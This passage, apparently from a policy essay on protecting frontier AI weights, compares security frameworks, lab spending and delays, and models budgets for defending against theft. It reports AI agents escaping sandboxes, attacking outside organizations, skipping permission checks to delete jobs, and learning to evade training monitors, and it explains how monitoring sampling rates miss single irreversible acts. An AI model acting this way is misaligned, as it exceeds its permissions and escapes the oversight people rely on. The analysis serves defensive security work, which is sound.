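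METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might put the code into practice. METR reads the code as requiring signatories to encrypt unreleased weights, limit unmonitored access to them and guard against insiders. These duties apply only to models at least as capable as some model that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense for protecting weights, since a thief could legally download something just as good.

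As an illustration, METR proposes SL3 protection before a company develops a model that succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of that length on every attempt, so it would probably have crossed this threshold by April 2026. The code does not require the threshold.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models used only inside the company. The framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, but the law does not specify how capable an attacker the developer must plan for. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation is unclear. The fines give companies a reason both to follow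 their frameworks and to commit to less in them.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

| Document | Assumed attacker | AI systems as insiders | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues | Top operations of the most capable states | An insider threat, with specific measures left for later | Further versions planned |
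| NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson | Many threats, with no required level | Agents count as "insiders" | Final version to follow public comments |
| August risk report by Anthropic | For weight theft: criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies | A separate threat model for misaligned AI | New report every three to six months |
| EU code of practice | Chosen by the company, but must include insiders and non-state outsiders | Loss of control is one of four risks to assess | At least yearly, and after major changes |
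| California's SB 53 | Chosen by the company | Covers risks from internal use | At least yearly |

A yearly review may be too slow for this threat. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete grows almost sixfold in a year. A review whenever a company trains or obtains a much more capable model would track the threat more closely, and the EU code and Anthropic's policy partly provide for this.

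### Promises and verified practice

None of these documents proves that the protections work. The August report lists ten controls on Anthropic's weights, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access and a list of permitted programs. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Withholding weaknesses from attackers is sensible, but it also prevents the public from judging how strong the controls are.

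The report also describes a lapse from May 2025 to April 2026, when about 50,000 contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models used them without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no worrying misuse. The failure did not involve a stronger attacker, and nobody could have detected it by reading the company's policy.

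Monitoring of internal AI systems was also uneven. Anthropic checked all traffic of some kinds but only 0.2% of another kind, in which models used tools. If those checks are random and independent, a single harmful request has a one in 500 chance of being checked. If an agent made 1,000 such requests, the chance that at least one would be checked is about 86%, though the monitor would still have to recognize the problem. Low sampling rates are therefore much better at finding persistent misbehavior than at finding one quick, irreversible act.

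In one such act, an agent deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. It was running without the usual permission checks because of old instructions, and automated monitoring covered neither the agent nor the employee who started the task. Staff noticed only because the jobs disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agent from skipping the checks.

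Outside checks are still limited. A METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring early in 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a review of whether it followed its procedures, but the reviewers don't examine whether the results were good. Its policy requires a full outside review of any risk report that has significant redactions and covers a model that can automate AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a public or private review of all or part of a report. Otherwise, a report can leave out important details of the company's security without any outside expert having to see them.

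## How laboratories spend on security, and proposals for spending under uncertainty

A laboratory can easily write a demanding policy, so the staff, computing power and time it gives up for security are better evidence of its priorities. No frontier laboratory appears to publish its security budget, but Anthropic and OpenAI both described sacrifices they made for security in 2026.

### Anthropic's staffing shift and training delay

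In early April 2026, Anthropic gave security priority over other work, including research where necessary, after judging that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams paused most new features. Some researchers also moved to safeguards and security from pretraining (the long first stage of training) and reinforcement learning (a later stage that rewards a model for completing tasks).

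Each team had to meet conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Tying the return to results makes it harder to declare success just because a deadline has passed. But Anthropic did not publish the conditions, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they were.

Assuming an engineer costs $500,000 a year, three months of work by 150 engineers costs about $19 million. Postponing features may have cost more. The effort also did not cover evaluations, and Anthropic later found that its models had broken into real organizations during them.

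*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announcing that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). Amodei said that no incident had prompted it.

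Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had also indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others were to follow, including several senior leaders. This is probably a bigger sacrifice than the one in April, which was temporary and relied mostly on product engineers.

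Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) describes a model by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote AI 2027, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

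The six weeks matter more for the security of the weights than this estimate suggests, because nobody can steal a model that does not exist yet, and the security team gets six more weeks to prepare. But outside attackers also improve during that time. At the fastest rate AISI has estimated, the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete grows by about 23% in six weeks, so the team has to improve the defenses by more than that to gain ground.

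Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that moving researchers away from building models was a loss either way. Investors seemed untroubled, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement.

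### OpenAI's two pauses

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI said the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total.

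OpenAI said monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, though the share varies widely between types of work. At that rate, a laboratory that spent $1 billion on running models under such monitoring would spend about another $200 million on the monitoring.

These measures soon failed. On September 20, an agent sent queries to a public chatbot during a test that should have had no internet access. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models until it had confirmed a fix and tested the system further. A laboratory that budgets only for the first repair may therefore need to stop work a second time.

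No comparable figures appear to be public for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The best available indication is an informal estimate by Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, in *Security*, a talk from May of that year. Thiergart judged that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, while some were well behind and a few might have started on parts of SL4. Thiergart also pointed out that an engineer had taken more than 500 documents on chip design from Google, which many people consider a leader in security. Laboratories may have improved a lot in the 18 months since.

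### What SL4 or SL5 would cost

The only public estimate of the cost of SL5 seems to come from Sella Nevo, who worked on both of RAND's studies. Nevo says in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 facilities would need tens of billions of dollars. The essay does not separate the cost of security from that of the chips, power and buildings any large data center needs, so the extra cost of SL5 could be much lower. Nobody appears to have published an estimate for SL4.

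Leading companies can raise sums this large. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut in November (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), but it also needs that money for computing power and research.

Delay may cost as much as construction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a 100-megawatt US data center a year late would cost more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5% of its total value. If the loss scales with size, a one-gigawatt facility would lose over $5 billion. The estimate covers delay from any cause, though the endowment was mainly concerned with permits and grid connections. If a site has to wait for power anyway, builders could add shielding and stronger barriers with little further delay.

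There is no public estimate of how much SL4 or SL5 would slow research. Thiergart thought that dividing information into compartments as strictly as US government programs do would have "prohibitive productivity costs", and that few engineers would agree to live beside a remote data center. It is also unclear whether a laboratory at SL5 could serve customers. If it could not, it would lose most of its income, which would matter far more than the cost of construction.

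### Building the slowest parts first

Nevo makes the best case for the SL5 Task Force's plan to prepare SL5 now and activate it within six months of a decision. If US national security suddenly depended on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would still be years from being able to do it. Developing the security tools early does not by itself slow AI research, because a laboratory would not have to use them until the threat justified it.

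In 2024, RAND called for investment "starting today". Investing early is meant to shorten the lead time, as is paying early for designs and a site.

Nevo would start with a feasibility study and small pilot facilities that run models but do not train them. The pilots could also protect a model that proved critical only after training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* says that proven technology, including one-way data links, is enough to build such facilities today. The facilities limit connections, keep their software fixed and admit few people, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. These restrictions make them a poor fit for a research team that changes its code every day.

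A laboratory might pay for all this and then activate it too late, because activation would slow every researcher and the executives who ordered it would lose ground to competitors. Even if they decided promptly, the laboratory would rely on its existing defenses until the new ones were working. If that took six months, the hacking tasks that AI can complete would become about 2.4 times as long at AISI's fastest estimated rate, so the existing defenses would need at least that much margin on the day of the decision.

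The company could reduce this problem by agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as a score on a hacking test, and letting an outside body confirm when a model reaches it. Nevo also allows that a government might require the protections. Neither would help if SL5 were unworkable, so Thiergart and colleagues want a standard that preserves productivity and that they can keep updating.

### Slowing development until security catches up

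Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes US legislation to slow frontier AI without stopping it. As Ortutay reports, the law would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Amodei also wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help develop its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

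Unlike every other proposal, delay works whatever method the attacker would have used. It is also quick, since a company can postpone a training run within days, while constructing a secure building takes years.

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. Amodei says the leading US companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The risk of losing a lead is a serious objection to a long pause by one company, but a much weaker objection to a law that binds all US developers, though such a law would not bind China.

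Other critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Lifland reports that a 60- to 90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day version, if Anthropic kept it up throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The ranges around these medians are very wide. The AI Futures Project thinks that making AI safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. It would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, it would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind.

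In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also objects to Anthropic's strategy of staying ahead so that others copy its good practices. He finds those practices "woefully inadequate" and thinks Anthropic's pursuit of the lead makes its competitors race as well.

Amodei replies that a full pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the technology has great benefits. This disagreement is mostly about whether anyone can align very capable AI soon, which security experts can't settle. For protecting weights, the narrower question is whether a delay lasts long enough to finish a specific improvement. In the spring, most of Anthropic's teams needed until early summer to meet their conditions, so six weeks may be too short. The company has said it can extend the delay if it is not satisfied in January.

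### Limiting what one breach can reach

A laboratory that doesn't know how the next attacker will get in can still limit what that attacker can reach. After July, OpenAI redesigned its research systems so that an intruder who controls one job or supporting service cannot reach the internet or other internal networks through it alone. In the spring, Anthropic retired shared internal services and required the remaining ones to verify each other's identity before communicating.

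This approach needs less forecasting than most, and each barrier gives the defenders another chance to notice an intruder.

Barriers do little good against an intruder who starts on a server that holds the weights, because a thief needs only one copy. They can also be faulty. OpenAI traced September's escape to a gap in its network restrictions, about a month after it had announced the stronger controls.

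The known harm in September was much smaller than in July, which is some evidence that the new controls helped. But the September agent was doing an information search rather than a hacking test, so it may have had less reason to attack anything. Kahn also reports that the research firm Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange the same weekend.

Separation is cheapest for weights, because few people need access to them. Separating algorithmic insights means keeping researchers from learning what their colleagues have discovered, which is the compartmentalization Thiergart considers too expensive.

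### Spending on AI defenders

OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Defenses that run on AI should then improve along with the attackers. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the company had used its strongest models to test its containment. Anthropic has used its models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes since it was developing Mythos Preview. Project Glasswing gave other defenders early access to that model.

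A laboratory can use its best model before anyone outside has it, but it loses that advantage if someone steals the model, or if the attacker is the model itself.

Nevo expects attackers to adopt new AI tools faster than defenders, who often have to evaluate them, get approval and coordinate with others before using them on critical systems. Nevo also warns that a compromised AI defender would make a system more vulnerable, because the AI would have access to the system and the trust of the people relying on it.

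Human review can be another weak point. Anthropic's automated monitors correctly flagged some flawed training tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms. Adding more monitors would not have fixed that. A model monitored during training may also learn to evade the monitor instead of avoiding the bad behavior. Anthropic says it modified its monitoring to avoid rewarding such evasion.

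Laboratories can handle some of these problems by giving AI defenders work that is easy to check, such as mathematical proofs or reports of software flaws, which engineers can confirm by reproducing the flaw. For urgent decisions, Anthropic now lets an automated monitor block a suspected escape and end the task before it alerts a person. A false alarm then ends one test run, which does much less harm than a break-in. Letting a monitor shut down a training run that had taken months would be much harder to justify.

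### What governments could supply

Nevo expects companies to spend too little on security, partly because much of the harm from a breach falls on others. Investing heavily also puts a company at a disadvantage against rivals that spend less.

Nevo wants the US government to provide several things that companies would struggle to get elsewhere:

- **Realistic attacks.** Intelligence agencies and Cyber Command would test important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical intrusion and deception.
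- **Information.** Agencies would collect intelligence on threats to AI systems and speed up clearances so that key staff could see it.
- **Technology.** The government would help chip makers use protections against tampering, some of which it has so far kept to itself.
- **Facilities.** The government would own full-scale SL5 data centers and run them in partnership with companies, as it does with some national laboratories.

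Governments can also make it worthwhile for companies to buy more security. RAND reviewed security rules in the nuclear, chemical, health care and other industries, and found that the bodies behind them did not believe market forces alone would produce adequate safeguards. Thiergart suggests rewarding high security with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that an exemption letting a 100-megawatt data center open a year sooner would be worth over $500 million to its owner, enough to fund a lot of security.

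The main difficulty is that government security procedures are poorly suited to AI companies. Thiergart considers the US clearance process too slow for the industry and notes that many technical staff, including some who are hard to replace, are not US citizens. Closer government involvement could also worsen the threat that RAND saw from a laboratory's own government.

Thiergart proposes adapting existing procedures where possible and creating new ones where necessary. Much of Nevo's list doesn't require everyone to have a security clearance. A government red team can test a laboratory without vetting its whole staff, and a chip maker can license a protection against tampering without joining a secret program. Government-owned data centers raise harder questions about who may enter and who is in charge.

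### Doubts that the strongest states can be stopped

The experts who told RAND that nothing could stop the strongest states have a fairly strong case. A company uses its weights constantly, so it can't keep them locked away. A state can keep trying for years and needs to succeed only once. A company that did isolate its weights completely might lose the lead to a competitor with worse security.

Supporters of SL5 accept part of this. Thiergart said that no system could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely and that the aim was to buy time. Delaying a theft can matter a lot, because a newer model may make the weights less valuable in the meantime. Cutting the chance of theft from 50% to 20% a year would raise the chance that the weights stay secret for three years from 12.5% to 51%.

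An owner who agrees with the skeptics that a determined state will eventually steal its model should also set aside money for responding to the theft, for example by warning likely victims and helping them fix the flaws that the model could exploit. None of the five proposals covers this.

### The price of secrecy and lost speed

Other skeptics worry that security measures would do more damage than theft. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* questions whether the security and staffing for an AI program on the scale of the Manhattan Project are feasible. Strict secrecy would also slow AI safety researchers and make it harder for outsiders to see what a laboratory is doing.

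A calculation with invented numbers shows how much security rules must reduce the risk of theft to justify slowing research. Suppose a laboratory is six months ahead of its closest rival and new security rules slow its research by 20%. After a year, it has lost 2.4 months of its lead. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the rules are worthwhile only if they reduce the yearly chance of theft by at least 40 percentage points. If they slow research by only 5%, a reduction of 10 points is enough.

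This gives laboratories a good reason to look for protections that interfere little with daily work. But the calculation includes only the laboratory's position in a race. It leaves out the harm to other people if criminals or a hostile state obtain the model, and much of the argument for SL5 is based on that harm.

### An illustrative budget

How an owner should divide a budget depends on how quickly attackers improve. The following example is only illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. A laboratory has $100 million and expects one serious attempt to steal its weights each year for four years. Three kinds of protection cost $50 million each, so it can afford two of them:

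- **Fast fixes**, such as updates and tighter permissions, work immediately. In the first year, they let 20% of attempts through.
- **Detection** also works immediately. In the first year, it fails to stop 40% of intruders in time.
- **A secure facility** takes three years to build. It then lets only 10% of attempts through, however good the attackers are at hacking, because it relies on physical limits.

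The failure rates of fast fixes and detection rise by 5 percentage points a year if attackers improve slowly, and by 20 points a year if attackers improve quickly. A theft succeeds only if it gets past every protection in place, so a laboratory with both protections, whose first-year failure rates are 20% and 40%, has an 8% chance of a theft that year (20% of 40%).

| Spending | Chance of a theft within four years, slow rise | Fast rise |
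|---|---|---|
| Fast fixes and detection | 44% | 93% |
| Fast fixes and facility | 59% | 82% |
| Detection and facility | 84% | 96% |

With a slow rise, the laboratory should buy fast fixes and detection, because the facility opens too late to make up for three years of weaker protection. That result favors the proposals to limit breaches and to use AI defenders, which both take effect soon and can improve over time. Over six years, however, the facility does better even with a slow rise, at 63% against 70%, so an owner with a longer horizon should start building.

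If the rise is fast, fast fixes and the facility are the best choice, but they still leave an 82% chance of theft, which is a failure. The laboratory would need to change something besides how it divides the money. The next table shows what each change would achieve on its own.

| Change, with a fast rise | Best spending | Chance of a theft |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fast fixes and facility | 82% |
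| The laboratory creates the model a year later | Fast fixes and facility | 78% |
| The government pays for the facility | All three | 67% |
| AI defenders keep detection as good as in the first year | Fast fixes and detection | 60% |
| Early preparation lets the facility open after two years | Fast fixes and facility | 58% |
| The whole industry slows, so attackers improve slowly | Fast fixes and detection | 44% |

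A laboratory that waits a year while others continue gains little, because it avoids only the first year, when its defenses work best. If it waited three years, until the facility was ready, the chance of a theft in the remaining year would be 8%, but few companies could afford to wait that long. An industry-wide slowdown reduces the risk much more in this example because it also slows the improvement of attackers' tools. It would help less if attackers could get equally good models from developers who had not slowed down.

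Early preparation, which the SL5 Task Force and Nevo recommend, is the most effective change a laboratory could make largely by itself. It ranks narrowly ahead of better AI defenders, though different numbers could easily reverse that order. The advantage also disappears if the laboratory pays for the preparation and then waits a year to start construction.

The tables count every theft as equally bad, so they leave out the main benefit of limiting what a breach can reach. If separation kept half of the laboratory's valuable models and insights away from a thief, an 82% chance of theft would mean the same average loss as a 41% chance of losing everything. This benefit is largest with a fast rise, when some attackers will probably get in whatever the laboratory buys.
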